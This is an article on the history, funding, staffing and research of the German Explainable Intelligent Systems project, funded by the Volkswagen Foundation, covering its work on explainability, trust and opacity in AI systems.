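# The Explainable Intelligent Systems (EIS) project: history, funding and structure

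## The Volkswagen Foundation's programme on artificial intelligence and society

Explainable Intelligent Systems (EIS) was a German research project on why, and for whom, the decisions of AI systems need to be explainable. Philosophers, computer scientists, psychologists and lawyers at Saarland University and TU Dortmund University worked on it, and the University of Bayreuth joined in 2022. The Volkswagen Foundation, a research funder in Hanover, paid for it with a planning grant in 2019 and a main grant from May 2021 to May 2024.

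### Why the question needs more than computer science

An employer might use software to score several hundred job applications and give a recruiter a list with the highest scores at the top. If the software learned its scoring from past hiring decisions, there may be no written rule the recruiter could check to see why one applicant ranked above another, and the programmers may not know why either.

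A system is explainable to a person if someone can make its workings or outputs understandable to that person. This property is called explainability, and research on it is called explainable AI (XAI). The definition mentions a person because different people need different explanations. A programmer looking for a fault may want to know which parts of a job application carried the most weight. A rejected applicant would rather know whether her age or a missing certificate counted against her. The recruiter needs to know enough to decide whether to follow the system's ranking.

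Computer scientists can build methods that extract reasons from such a system. Psychologists have to test whether a recruiter who reads those reasons then chooses better or only feels more confident. Lawyers have to work out what the employer owes the applicant, and who is liable if the ranking discriminated. Philosophers have to consider whether a recruiter who follows a ranking she cannot understand is still answerable for the decision in the way we would want.

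On its website, EIS included choosing a job applicant, medical treatment and self-driving cars among its high-stakes examples. It used the term "societal desiderata" for what society wants from AI systems, such as trustworthiness and responsible decisions. People often claim that explanations are necessary for meeting these demands. EIS treated exactly how understanding contributes to them as an open question, and expected the answer to vary from case to case.

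### The Foundation

According to the Volkswagen Foundation's *About us*, the foundation is Germany's largest private non-profit funder of academic research and is not affiliated with the car manufacturer.

The Foundation's connection to Volkswagen is historical. After the Second World War, several parties claimed the Volkswagen plant in Wolfsburg, which the National Socialists had built mainly to produce armaments. West Germany's federal government and the state of Lower Saxony settled the dispute in 1961 by turning the company into a stock corporation. They sold 60 percent of it to the public, kept 20 percent each, and used the proceeds to set up a foundation, according to zukunft.niedersachsen's *History & Financing*. The Foundation started work in 1962 with one billion Deutschmarks. It now has 4.3 billion euros in capital and approved more than 300 million euros for research and teaching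 in 2025.

The Foundation still receives some money from the company, because it is entitled to the value of the yearly dividend on about 30 million Volkswagen shares that Lower Saxony holds. According to the Foundation's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2018*, this money goes into a separate fund for universities and institutes in Lower Saxony. The fund distributed 133.1 million euros in 2018. The AI programme was part of the Foundation's general funding, which gave 70.8 million euros to outside applicants in the same year. None of the three EIS universities is in Lower Saxony. The dividend therefore does not seem to affect EIS, and nothing in these arrangements gives the carmaker a say in which projects the Foundation picks.

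### How the programme arose

The idea for the AI programme goes back to an international workshop on the future of robotics, held from 25 to 28 September 2016 and partly funded by the Foundation. Florentin Wörgötter, a researcher at the University of Göttingen, chaired it. The organisers listed in the University of Göttingen's *Robotics in the 21st century* (2016) came from universities and institutes in Europe, Japan and the United States, and in their invitation they called for better integration of the sciences that contribute to robotics.

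In a 2019 interview with Jones, *We Need Interdisciplinary Cooperation on Equal Terms*, Franz Dettenwanger, one of the AI programme's two directors, recalled that several of the engineers there said they needed experts in ethics, law and the social sciences to study the effects of AI on society "before it is too late". The other director, Hanna Wielandt, said the programme was also meant to build on a scheme the Foundation had been running in computational social science, in which young researchers applied new technical methods to social questions.

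Before going to the trustees, the staff wanted to know whether enough researchers would be interested and whether engineers and social scientists could work together as equals. They invited about 50 researchers to a workshop in Einbeck, a town in Lower Saxony, in October 2017. Dettenwanger remembered it as lasting a week, but *Dr Jennifer Edmond participates in the Volkswagen Foundation interdisciplinary workshop*, from Trinity College Dublin's Centre for Digital Humanities, gives the dates as 4 to 7 October.

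Much of the discussion in Einbeck was about how to prepare a joint project so that no discipline ends up as the junior partner. The Foundation's staff were convinced afterwards that the programme would be worthwhile. They also concluded that research cultures and vocabularies differed a great deal, and that teams would need time to find a common language before they could write a good proposal. The planning grant was meant to give them that time. The trustees approved the programme in November 2017.

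This is the funder's own account, given two years later, and the response of 50 invited researchers is weak evidence of demand. The number of applications that followed is better evidence. The Einbeck workshop may have contributed to some of them. Ulrike Bischler, a funding officer, recalled in the Volkswagen Foundation's *AI & Society* that the first teams formed at the workshop and that the first call benefited enormously.

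The programme has gone by several names. Its German title translates as "Artificial Intelligence – Its Impact on Tomorrow's Society", but the Foundation later settled on "Artificial Intelligence and the Society of the Future" in English. Some documents date the programme to 2017, when the trustees decided on it, and others to 2018, when the first call opened. These names and dates all refer to the same programme, called the AI and Society initiative here.

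### The rules

The Volkswagen Foundation set the first two deadlines for 5 July 2018 and 4 July 2019 in its launch notice, *Artificial Intelligence*. The details that follow come from *Artificial Intelligence and the Society of the Future*, the Foundation's leaflet for applicants from November 2019. The leaflet is later than both deadlines, but the launch notice already had the same maximum amount and duration for the large grants, so the main terms had probably not changed.

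Applicants needed a doctorate and a post at a university or research institute. A German institution had to submit the full proposal, but partners from abroad were welcome. Each team had to combine engineering with the social sciences or the humanities. The leaflet addresses the call to "the social and engineering sciences" and describes the involvement of humanities disciplines as merely "possible", but its general conditions accept them as a full alternative to the social sciences. A team with philosophers at its centre, like EIS, was therefore eligible, although the call was aimed primarily at social scientists and engineers.

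There were two kinds of grant.

- A **planning grant** paid up to 150,000 euros for nine to twelve months. The team was to use the time to find its members, agree on a topic and write a full proposal. It could hire doctoral students only if it had secured money for the whole of their doctorates.
- A **full grant** paid up to 1.5 million euros over up to four years, for as many as five working groups.

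Five groups sharing the maximum grant equally over four years would each have had 75,000 euros a year, enough for roughly one research post. The Foundation asked for a separate budget for each principal investigator (PI), the researcher responsible for a part of a funded project. The Foundation paid the direct costs of the research but not general overheads, so the universities had to fund buildings and administration from other sources.

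The Foundation ruled out projects that developed AI further without considering its effects on society. It also would not fund social scientists to use AI merely as a new method for their existing questions, a restriction that is clearer in the German version of the leaflet, *Künstliche Intelligenz* (Volkswagen Foundation, 2019). Teams could not submit a proposal that was already with another funder.

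For a planning grant, a team described its project in up to three pages. Staff checked that the application fitted the programme, the reviewers gave brief written assessments, and a decision followed within about six months. Rejected teams could not expect detailed comments. A full grant took about ten months and two stages:

1. The team sent in a pre-proposal of up to five pages, with a work plan and a budget. After a formal check by the staff, an international panel drew up a shortlist.
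2. The shortlisted teams wrote full proposals and presented them to the panel in Hanover.

The panel had eight to ten members, and the Foundation varied the membership to suit the topics of each round. The panel judged proposals on the relevance and originality of the topic, the need for interdisciplinary work and what that work would add, the potential for new methods, the expected advance in knowledge, and the make-up of the team. The German leaflet does not list the advance in knowledge separately. Wielandt told Jones that the programme was explicitly aimed at high-risk projects, including ones whose outcome nobody could yet foresee.

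A planning grant was optional and gave no formal advantage in the competition for a full grant, though a year of paid preparation probably helped. EIS received both grants, as did a team led from Bonn studying how AI changes science. The Bonn team received its planning grant in December 2019, according to the University of Bonn's *How is Artificial Intelligence Changing Science*, and its full grant in 2021. The University of Mannheim's *1.5 Mio Funding from VW Foundation for work on social impact* reports that a Mannheim project on AI in cities also began with seed money from the Foundation before it won 1.5 million euros. These successes do not show how many teams with planning grants failed to win full grants.

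### Rounds and totals

The Foundation awarded full grants in three rounds.

| Round | Planning grants | Full grants | Money for full grants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First (deadline July 2018) | 19, from more than 120 applications | 6 | about 7 million euros for five of them |
| Second (deadline July 2019) | 17, from 75 applications | 8, from 83 outlines | about 12 million euros |
| Third (announced 2021) | no separate figure | 7 | 9.8 million euros |

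The first round's planning grants, including the one for EIS, drew far more interest than the staff had expected, and fewer than one application in six succeeded. The Foundation reported a success rate of 13.6 percent for that round's full grants, which works out to six awards from 44 applications. The Volkswagen Foundation's early notice, *Five Projects Approved in "Artificial Intelligence" Funding Initiative*, mentions only five projects, but the interview and the annual report both mention six, so the sixth was presumably approved later.

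Explainability was already a theme among those five. A team led from Duisburg-Essen wanted to know what happens when people talk to a machine that is a "black box" to them, and how the machine's transparency changes their picture of it. Researchers in Kaiserslautern, Hamburg, Friedrichshafen and Birmingham compared human and algorithmic decisions in criminal justice. The project closest to EIS was at Leibniz University Hannover, where philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists received about 1.4 million euros to study bias in algorithmic decisions. Their first example was the selection of job applicants. They asked how to keep such decisions free of discrimination, while EIS asked what explanations could contribute, but the two overlap a good deal.

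The Volkswagen Foundation's *Jahresbericht 2019* is the source of the planning figures for the second round, which give a success rate of about 23 percent. The report also lists a rate of 17.9 percent for planning grants, which matches its totals for the year of 36 awards from 201 applications. Since 36 is the sum of 19 and 17, that total probably covers both rounds. The 36 grants cost 5.1 million euros, or about 142,000 euros each, so most teams must have received close to the maximum.

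Competition for the full grants of the second round was stiffer, and about one outline in ten succeeded. The foundation funded eight projects with a total of about 12 million euros, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Volkswagen Foundation funds two AI projects at the Max Planck Institute*, whose researchers took part in two of them. The main grant for EIS was most likely awarded in this round too. It started in May 2021, too late for the first round, and the Volkswagen Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence* does not list EIS among the seven projects of the third. Those seven included one on accountability and interpretability in AI systems that process images, and others on local journalism and remote therapy.

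On 7 and 8 November 2019, while the second round was still under review, the Foundation held a meeting at Herrenhausen Palace in Hanover for the projects it had funded so far. More than 100 researchers came, and outside groups such as AlgorithmWatch, which monitors automated decision-making, also contributed.

The programme has since closed. *Artificial Intelligence and the Society of the Future (completed)* lists 21 full grants, which matches the total from the three rounds, and 48 planning grants. The Volkswagen Foundation's later retrospective gives the overall cost as 35.9 million euros but describes the 48 as "planning grants and workshops". A rough calculation supports the second description. If the sixth project of the first round cost about as much as the average of the other five, the full grants came to about 30.2 million euros and the first 36 planning grants to another 5.1 million.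 That leaves about 0.6 million for the last twelve awards, roughly a third of the 1.7 million that twelve more planning grants of the usual size would have cost. The published figures are too heavily rounded to settle the point.

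## From a university lecture to a funded consortium, 2014 to April 2021

EIS grew out of an ethics course for computer science students at Saarland University in Saarbrücken. When the Volkswagen Foundation's planning grant began in 2019, the course had been running for several years and some future members of the project had already published together.

### "Ethics for Nerds"

Holger Hermanns, a professor of computer science at Saarland University, became interested in ethics while helping to prepare a large grant proposal. He learned at a very late stage that a main application would be the "controlled termination of non-cooperating space objects". In Prußky's *Ethics for Nerds*, an article for the Foundation's website, Hermanns recalls that it was unclear whether this meant space debris or "Star Wars". He was alarmed and asked his colleagues for their views, and those conversations led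 to the course.

*How does artificial intelligence make decisions?* (Saarland Informatics Campus, 2020), the press release announcing the project's main grant, dates the university's work on the ethics of digital technology to 2014. Hermanns developed the lecture with Kevin Baum, who had master's degrees in computer science and philosophy, and Sarah Sterz, who had taken the course as a student. The release gives 2016 as the lecture's first year. Baum's curriculum vitae (2024) also lists a smaller seminar with Hermanns in the summer of 2015, under the German version of the lecture's title.

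*Ethics for Nerds* (Baum and Sterz, 2022) describes the course. Students learn the main moral theories and practise building and checking formal arguments. They then apply these skills to current topics such as surveillance, machine learning and machine explainability, and finish with more speculative topics such as robot ethics. The format has to work for several hundred participants a year. The course was an elective, and Hermanns and other professors paid for it from their chairs' budgets.

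It also shared a prize for university teaching from the Stifterverband, a German donors' association, with a project from Kaiserslautern. The public chose the winner by text message, so the prize is better evidence of the course's popularity than of its quality. According to Saarland Informatics Campus' *Lecture "Ethics for Nerds" at Saarland University wins "Hochschulperle" 2019*, the two projects were very close when the counting system failed under a record 6,756 votes.

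### The founding question

In the 2020 press release, Baum said the idea for EIS came from the lecture. The teachers had noticed that explainability seemed to matter for a range of demands society makes on AI. Baum wanted to know how far this connection holds, and why. He also asked whether the methods XAI researchers were producing could do what people expected of them, and what we could learn if they could not.

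Lena Kästner, the junior professor of philosophy at Saarland University who led the project, said in the same release that we can trust AI systems only if we understand why they make their decisions. Her statement nearly assumes an answer to Baum's question, and in some of its papers the group gives reasons to doubt that more understanding leads to more trust.

Baum gave his account after the award, but his publications are consistent with it. In 2017 he wrote about the trustworthiness of intelligent systems with the philosopher Eva Schmidt and the computer scientist Maximilian Köhl. In 2018 he published on machine ethics and explainability with Hermanns and Timo Speith, who worked in both philosophy and computer science, and on algorithms in personnel selection with the psychologists Markus Langer and Cornelius König. Baum had therefore already worked with these researchers before the planning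 grant, although one purpose of the grant was to bring strangers together.

### The planning grant and its dates

Public records give different start dates for EIS. The Volkswagen Foundation's project database entry, *Explainable Intelligent Systems (EIS)*, lists a grant of 149,900 euros from 1 April to 31 December 2019. The amount was 100 euros below the programme's maximum, and the period was the shortest it allowed. The university's press release dates the start of the support to February 2019, while the project page of Hermanns' research group, Saarland University's *EIS*, gives March. Baum's curriculum vitae lists him as working in the project "since 2018".

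The Foundation made the payments, so its dates are the best guide to when the money was available. The other dates may refer to the award letter or the first joint work, but the sources that give them do not explain them. The year 2018 would fit the writing of the application, which was due that July. The team evidently considered itself active before April, because the project's own *Activities* list includes a talk that Langer gave in Paris in early March 2019.

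### What the team did in 2019

The team presented its conference panel, "Explainable Intelligent Systems and the Trustworthiness of Artificial Experts", three times between July and September 2019, in Rome, Bochum and Athens. Its four papers divided the project's question among the disciplines.

| Paper | Authors | Main disciplines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Why Explainable AI Matters Morally* | Baum, Hermanns, Speith | Philosophy and computer science |
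| *Artificial Intelligent Systems: Reasonable Trust Requires Rationalizing Explanations* | Bräuer, Schmidt, Wessels | Philosophy |
| *What Kind of Explanation Shall Artificial Experts Provide?* | Kästner, Oster, Sesing | Philosophy and law |
| *How the Kind of Explanation Affects People's Reactions to Artificial Experts* | Feldkamp, König, Langer | Psychology |

Only two of the papers seem to have crossed disciplines, so at this stage the collaboration partly meant presenting side by side. The speakers varied by location. According to *EIS Symposium at EuroCogSci 2019 in Bochum* (Explainable Intelligent Systems, 2019), the team used the Bochum session to give junior researchers a chance to speak to an international audience.

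Members also spoke to people who might have to deal with such systems in their work. In June, Baum addressed Germany's freedom of information commissioners on the case for transparent algorithms and the trade-offs involved. In September, he and the legal scholar Andreas Sesing presented a paper to lawyers in Bremen on how explainable machine-aided decisions need to be.

The largest event of the year was the workshop *Issues in Explainable AI: Blackboxes, Recommendations, and Levels of Explanation*, held in Saarbrücken from 30 September to 2 October 2019. It was the first in a series. The project's programme lists 15 speakers and commentators, nine of them from outside Saarland University and TU Dortmund. The guests included philosophers from Cambridge and Zurich, psychologists from Bielefeld and Munich, and the law professor Silja Vöneky from Freiburg. Most slots had a 30-minute talk and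 45 minutes of discussion. One of the questions was whether regulation or technical development should come first.

The workshop included a public evening at Saarbrücken's city hall, held in German and titled "Understanding. Responsibility. Trust." Vöneky gave a talk and then joined a panel with Kästner, the psychologist Clemens Stachl and Steffen-Werner Meyer, the deputy head of Saarland's data protection authority. Schmidt (2019) reported in *EIS at the Volkswagen Foundation's Kick-Off Symposium* that four members took a poster about the project to the Foundation's meeting in Hanover in November.

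### Explainability as a requirement on software

Non-functional requirements are the qualities software must have, such as security or ease of use, as opposed to the tasks it must perform. In *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement* (2019), Köhl, Baum and colleagues proposed treating explainability as one of these requirements. They wanted to work out how developers could find out what explanations people need, specify them as requirements and check whether the finished system meets them. They used a hypothetical hiring system as their example. Their long-term aim was a standard process for certifying software as explainable.

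The requirement "the system must be explainable" is too vague to check. Bohlender and Köhl, two of the paper's authors, had already worked on this problem. Their *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (2019) starts by defining an explanation. Something explains an aspect X of a system to a target group G if taking it in makes any representative member of G understand X. A system is explainable to G with respect to X if there is some means of producing such an explanation. The means can be the system itself, another program or a human expert.

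Their example is a car's navigation system that directs a driver off the motorway and back on at the next junction because it has received a message about an accident in between. The raw message log and a map symbol marking the accident both contain the relevant information. The log might explain the detour to an engineer, but an average driver would get more from the symbol. Under this definition, feeling that one understands is not enough.

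Bohlender and Köhl also suggested that the definition could include context, since a person with little time may not be able to follow an explanation that would otherwise work. *Elicitation and Documentation of Explainability Requirements* describes how Köhl and colleagues included context in a sentence template for writing requirements. For the hiring software, a company might require that rejected applicants can understand from reading their rejection letter why they ranked below the people it invited. Testers could check this with a sample of applicants.

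Baum called the paper "EIS-influenced" in *Paper accepted for RE'19* (2019), a post on the project's website. That description seems about right, because the conference had accepted the paper by 25 June, less than three months after the planning grant formally began, and the authors also had funding from the German Research Foundation and the European Research Council.

Speith later revised the definition with two computer scientists from Hannover. Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021) kept the context but replaced the target group with an "addressee", and added an explainer who gives the information. They required only that the information enable the addressee to understand, whereas Bohlender and Köhl had required that it make her understand. The new condition is weaker, because people do not always use information that would have helped them. The older wording is still in use. *In Terms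 of Explainability* (2026), on systems that explain themselves, has a target group and a context in its most general requirement.

### From an explanation to what people want

A requirement of this kind specifies who must understand what, but not why. *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster et al., 2021) addressed that question. Its eight authors came from psychology, philosophy, computer science and law, so the paper was more of a joint effort than the 2019 panel.

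They first reviewed more than 100 publications that present XAI as a way to satisfy some demand on AI systems. They found 29 such demands, or "desiderata", including fairness, safety, trust and legal compliance, and linked them to five classes of people: users, developers, deployers, regulators and those affected by a system's decisions. Most of the publications only claimed that explanations would help, and few tested the claim. Where a publication did not identify who held a desideratum, they assigned it to a class themselves, mostly by common sense.

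Their model connects explanations to desiderata in three steps:

1. An explanation method provides information about the system.
2. The information helps a particular person understand the system or one of its decisions.
3. That understanding affects how far the person's desideratum is satisfied.

Context affects the second and third steps. For instance, the same information may help less under time pressure, and people tend to want more information when a decision goes against them.

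The authors also distinguish two ways of satisfying a desideratum. It is "substantially" satisfied if the system has the desired property, such as fairness, and "epistemically" satisfied if the person can tell whether the system has it. Explanations can always help with epistemic satisfaction, but often they cannot provide substantial satisfaction by themselves.

Suppose a rejected applicant wants to know whether the software treated her fairly. She needs to understand what lowered her score, so a suitable method would pick out the details of her application that mattered most. A programmer might learn this from a table of numerical weights, but she might not understand the table, and a sentence about a missing certificate could be enough for her. If the explanation shows that her age counted against her, she can judge that the decision was unfair, but only a change to the software or its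 use will fix that.

The employer may want to know whether the software complies with discrimination law. A comparison of how the software scores older and younger applicants would help with this, though a specialist may have to interpret it for the management. An explanation of one rejection would be of little use. The employer also has reasons to limit what applicants learn. If applicants know exactly how a selection test works, they may be able to game it, and then it no longer picks out suitable people. Explanations can also make a system less popular. In an earlier experiment by Langer and other colleagues, participants who were given additional information about an automated selection system found it more transparent but accepted it less.

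The model is also meant to help find out why an explanation has failed. If the applicant still cannot judge whether the decision was fair, the company can check whether she understood the information, whether it was the right information, and whether the method could have produced better information. If she understands the decision and it is unfair, a better explanation will not help.

This gives a partial answer to Baum's question. Explanations can let people check for fairness or responsibility, but they do not guarantee either. Trust is especially difficult, because someone who learns where a system tends to fail may reasonably trust it less. The model is a proposal about how these things are connected. The paper uses hypothetical application scenarios and leaves open what exactly counts as understanding.

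Members of the group later worked on parts of the model. In 2021 Langer, Baum and others published a study of how different kinds of information about automated job interviews affect applicants' reactions. Members also argued that developers should aim for trustworthiness because explanations do not reliably produce trust. A 2022 paper by Baum, Schmidt, Speith and a fourth author focused on responsibility and on systems that give reasons for their outputs.

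### The award and the 16-month gap

Saarland University announced the main grant of around 1.5 million euros over three years on 15 December 2020. By the Foundation's dates, the grant started in May 2021, 16 months after the planning grant ended. The university made the funding sound continuous by writing in its release that the planning grant had been "transferred" to a full grant.

The ten-month selection procedure might account for much of this if the team applied at the end of its planning grant. But EIS's application date is not in the public records, and if the project competed in the second round, its outline was due as early as July 2019.

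The work continued during the gap. Speith and Daniel Oster, one of the 2021 paper's three lead authors, taught a course on AI at Saarland University in the summer of 2020, and Kästner and Schmidt gave talks that autumn. Langer and colleagues posted their paper in February 2021. Explainable Intelligent Systems announced its publication in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* on 13 April, before the main grant began.

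There is no evidence of a bridging grant from the Foundation. The 2021 paper acknowledges seven numbered Volkswagen Foundation grants. Six of these have consecutive numbers, and the December announcement lists six investigators, so they are probably the separate parts of the main grant, and the seventh is probably the planning grant. The paper also acknowledges the European Research Council and the German Research Foundation's grant for the Center for Perspicuous Computing (CPEC), a larger research centre in Saarbrücken and Dresden with Hermanns as its spokesperson. This funding may have covered some of the work in 2020. Baum's curriculum vitae lists him as employed at the university without a break from 2015 to 2022, so some members probably carried on in posts they already had, but it does not show who paid his salary during the gap.

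## The main grant, May 2021 to May 2024: money, sites and people

The Volkswagen Foundation's project database lists the main grant at 1,859,990 euros for the period from 1 May 2021 to 31 May 2024. Saarland University had announced a smaller sum in December 2020, around 1.5 million euros, which was also the programme's ceiling for a single project.

Neither the database entry nor the announcement explains the additional 360,000 euros or so. The grant ran for 37 months instead of the announced three years, but at the announced rate the extra month would have cost only about 42,000 euros.

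The Foundation may have added money after the award. TU Dortmund's *New Collaborative Project on AI Decisions* lists EIS among the eight projects that shared the second round's 12 million euros. The average of 1.5 million euros per project fits the original announcement, but the total is rounded, so EIS could also have had a larger share from the start.

The main grant averaged about 50,000 euros a month. Including the planning grant, EIS received 2,009,890 euros, about 5.6 percent of the whole programme's cost of 35.9 million euros.

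### Investigators and staff

EIS had six principal investigators. Its team page describes their research interests but not their tasks, so one can only infer from those interests who worked on what.

| Investigator | Discipline | University | Relevant interests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lena Kästner (project lead) | Philosophy | Saarland, then Bayreuth | Scientific explanation, causal reasoning |
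| Eva Schmidt | Philosophy | TU Dortmund | Reasons for belief and for action |
| Ulla Wessels | Philosophy | Saarland | Ethics, societal desiderata for intelligent systems |
| Holger Hermanns | Computer science | Saarland | Understandable computing systems, accountability of algorithms |
| Markus Langer | Psychology | Saarland, later Freiburg | Trust in AI, decisions that people make with AI |
| Georg Borges | Law | Saarland | Autonomous systems, data protection law |

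The Foundation's leaflet for applicants allowed at most five working groups. Kästner and Wessels belonged to the same department at the time of the award, so the Foundation may have counted them as one group.

The team page lists 21 researchers, not counting student assistants. Astrid Schomäcker, a philosopher with additional training in cognitive science, coordinated the project as a postdoc. The other postdocs were Timo Speith, the computer scientist Hanwei Zhang, and the lawyers Andreas Sesing and Afolabi Adekemi. A more senior lawyer, Bernd Scholl, also belonged to the team.

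Of the seven doctoral students, Veronika Lazar, Tim Hunsicker and Felix Kares worked in psychology, and Sara Mann, Barnaby Crook, Thorsten Helfer and Daniel Oster in philosophy. Some of their topics were close to the project's question. Mann, for instance, studied when people can understand an opaque system through explanations produced after the fact. Helfer's topic, desires and theories of well-being, was less closely related. Oster, a lead author on the 2021 paper on desiderata, has died. His colleagues kept his entry on the page and wrote that he is "sorely missed".

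Kevin Baum and Sarah Sterz were associated researchers. They and Speith are listed under both philosophy and computer science, and all three had degrees in both subjects. The only others listed under computer science are Hermanns and Zhang. Eleven of the 21 researchers are listed under philosophy, so by headcount EIS was mainly a philosophy project.

The page does not show whom the grant paid. If a research post costs about 75,000 euros a year, 50,000 euros a month would cover about eight posts. The page lists 13 people besides the investigators and the two associates, so some probably worked part-time, stayed for only part of the three years or had other funding.

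### The move to Bayreuth

On 9 July 2021, two months after the grant began, Kästner gave a talk on guiding XAI research as a candidate for a post in Bayreuth (University of Bayreuth, *Philosophy, Computer Science & Artificial Intelligence Job Talks*, 2021). The University of Bayreuth's *Prof. Dr. Lena Kästner* mentions a brief appointment at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. She took up the new Bayreuth professorship for philosophy, computer science and artificial intelligence on 15 February 2022, as Wilhelm (2022) reported on the project's website.

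The leadership of EIS moved to Bayreuth with Lena Kästner. Crook, Speith and Schomäcker were all on her team there by the end of the year (University of Bayreuth, *Prof. Lena Kästner*, 2022). EIS added Bayreuth to the universities on its home page. TU Dortmund's page about the project still lists only Saarland and Dortmund, presumably because nobody updated it.

Langer also left Saarbrücken and was at the University of Freiburg by June 2024, when Speith, Crook, Langer and colleagues published *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*. EIS did not add Freiburg to its list of sites. Of the six investigators, only Hermanns, Wessels and Borges remained in Saarbrücken.

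### Trust and trustworthiness

Many researchers justify work on XAI by saying that explanations will lead people to trust AI systems. In *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*, Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021) called this idea the "Explainability-Trust-Hypothesis" and argued that the evidence does not support it as a general claim. The six authors came from philosophy, psychology and computer science.

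Some of the experiments they reviewed found that explanations increased trust, while others found no effect or a decrease. In one study, too much information eroded trust. In another, by a group that included Langer and Baum, an explanation did not change healthcare professionals' views of how just automated scheduling decisions were. Some of this evidence is indirect because it concerns perceived justice or fairness, which usually goes along with trust but is distinct from it.

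The mixed results are not surprising. A person who already trusts a system completely cannot trust it more after an explanation. An explanation may also reveal a fault or be too technical for the person to use. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of research on user trust, discusses the hypothesis and adds that explanations can help people see when they should not trust a system.

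Kästner and colleagues recommended that developers aim for trustworthiness instead. Trust is an attitude that a person has, while trustworthiness is a property of the system. They defined a system as trustworthy to a person in a given context if it meets two conditions:

1. The system works properly in that context.
2. If the person came to believe that it works properly, she would be justified in believing so.

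The second condition makes trustworthiness depend on the person, though it does not yet require her to believe anything. A new system for detecting cancer might be trustworthy to the engineer who built it and knows it in detail, but not to an oncologist who knows nothing about how it works.

People's trust in a system does not always match its trustworthiness. A judge may trust a racist system for assessing defendants, and an elderly driver may distrust a navigation system that he knows to be reliable. The authors gave priority to trustworthiness partly because developers have more control over it than over trust, which also depends on advertising, people's earlier experiences and the opinions of people they know. Another reason is moral, since an untrustworthy system in a courtroom is likely to do more harm than a trustworthy one, whether or not the judge trusts it. A system that works well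 may also earn trust over time as people have good experiences with it.

Explanations are relevant to the second condition because an accurate one can help a person understand the system, and that understanding can justify her belief that it works properly. The paper presents this as a point about justification, which experiments cannot settle. But psychologists would have to test whether a particular explanation gives a recruiter enough understanding, and the paper leaves open which explanations are good enough. A long record of good results could presumably justify the same belief without an explanation, so on this argument explanations are useful but not indispensable.

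The definition also depends heavily on the phrase "works properly", which the authors deliberately left vague. They did say that a hiring system must be fair to work properly, even if fairness isn't in its requirements. Much of the moral disagreement about such systems therefore falls under the first condition.

### Why a system is hard to understand

An explanation can also fail because it addresses the wrong obstacle. *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* (Mann, Crook and colleagues, 2023) calls a system opaque if something prevents people from knowing or understanding how it works. The paper distinguishes eight sources of opacity and suggests remedies for each. Three of them (missing tools, lack of resources and lost knowledge) were absent from the earlier overviews it compares.

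| Source of opacity | Example | Possible remedies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complexity | A neural network has millions of parameters | Simplify the model, or explain only the relevant part |
| Foreign representation | A network responds to patterns that mean nothing to people | Translate the patterns into human concepts, or use a model that people can read from the start |
| Missing skills or background knowledge | A layperson receives an explanation meant for programmers | Adapt explanations to their audience, educate users, or defer to experts |
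| Missing tools | Nobody has developed a suitable method of analysis | Develop one, such as a way to visualise the system |
| Lack of resources | An analysis takes too much computing power, time or money | Provide more, or choose a less demanding model or method |
| Dependence on other experts | Programmers use code from others that they cannot assess | Have experts work together, and build institutions that laypeople can rely on |
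| Lost knowledge | Specialists in COBOL, a programming language from the 1950s, retire | Document systems, train successors, or replace old software |
| Intentional concealment | A company keeps its scoring method secret | Use legislation, open-source software, reverse engineering or whistle-blowing |

Mann and colleagues called the first two sources architectural, the next three analytical and the last three socio-technical. The distinctions are not sharp, since lost knowledge, for example, is also a lack of background knowledge. Several sources can also affect the same system.

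Checking for them in the right order can save effort. Mann and colleagues suggested asking first whether someone is hiding the system on purpose, and then whether experts can understand it. If experts can, the problem is probably that laypeople lack something experts have. If they can't, the cause may be the system's complexity or the way it represents information. When an employer keeps its software's scoring method secret, a better XAI method does little to help a rejected job applicant learn how she was scored. She needs a legal right to the information, or someone who can reconstruct the method from outside.

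Concealment can also be useful, however. It can keep applicants from gaming a selection test, and designers can make programs easier to use by hiding complexity from the user. The taxonomy does not establish when opacity is acceptable. The authors presented their remedies as first suggestions, which they still had to check with practitioners.

### Understanding as a set of abilities

The 2021 model by Langer and colleagues is hard to test because it leaves open what counts as understanding. In their 2024 paper, Speith and colleagues tried to fill this gap with an account that several disciplines could accept, that covered different kinds of understanding and that let researchers measure them. The account also had to show how understanding helps with demands such as fairness.

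Their proposal was to describe understanding through what a person can do. They grouped the relevant abilities into six clusters and illustrated them with a hiring system that ranks applicants, one of whom they called April:

- Recognising: the hiring manager can see from the output that April is in tenth place.
- Assessing: April can judge whether the reasons for her rejection were adequate.
- Predicting: a careers consultant can tell roughly how the system will rank her.
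- Intervening: April can change her application to improve her rank, or a developer can change the software to make it fairer.
- Explaining: someone can describe what caused a result, or how the parts of the system produce it.
- Designing: a developer can specify the parts of a system and how they work together to meet its requirements. Training a neural network is not enough for this.

The later abilities tend to be more demanding, but the order is not strict. A person might be able to explain how a system reached a result without knowing enough about hiring to judge whether the result was appropriate. Not everyone needs the most demanding abilities. To know whether the system treated her fairly, April needs to be able to assess how characteristics such as her sex influenced her rejection. An auditor who checks the whole system needs to be able to assess its statistical behaviour and predict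 that it will stay fair. If the system is unfair, a developer has to be able to intervene.

This is more precise than asking for a "sufficient understanding" of an AI system, a phrase that Speith and colleagues criticised in connection with the European Union's proposed AI Act. It also gives psychologists something to measure. In earlier studies by other groups, some participants chose between equally accurate classifiers that used different strategies, which tests assessing. Others worked out what a decision tree would output for a given input, which tests predicting. The authors knew of no experiment that tested designing.

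One objection is that someone may have an ability without understanding anything. A hiring manager could recite an explanation she does not grasp, or guess correctly what the system will do. Speith and colleagues replied that neither reciting nor lucky guessing counts as explaining or predicting. Researchers can detect both by asking participants to rephrase the explanation or to predict a range of new cases. They cannot rely on participants' reports, because people may feel they understand when they do not.

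Conversely, a person might understand a system but be unable to put that understanding into words. The authors accepted that abilities may not capture everything about understanding. They wanted a concept useful for XAI and left the full definition to other philosophers.

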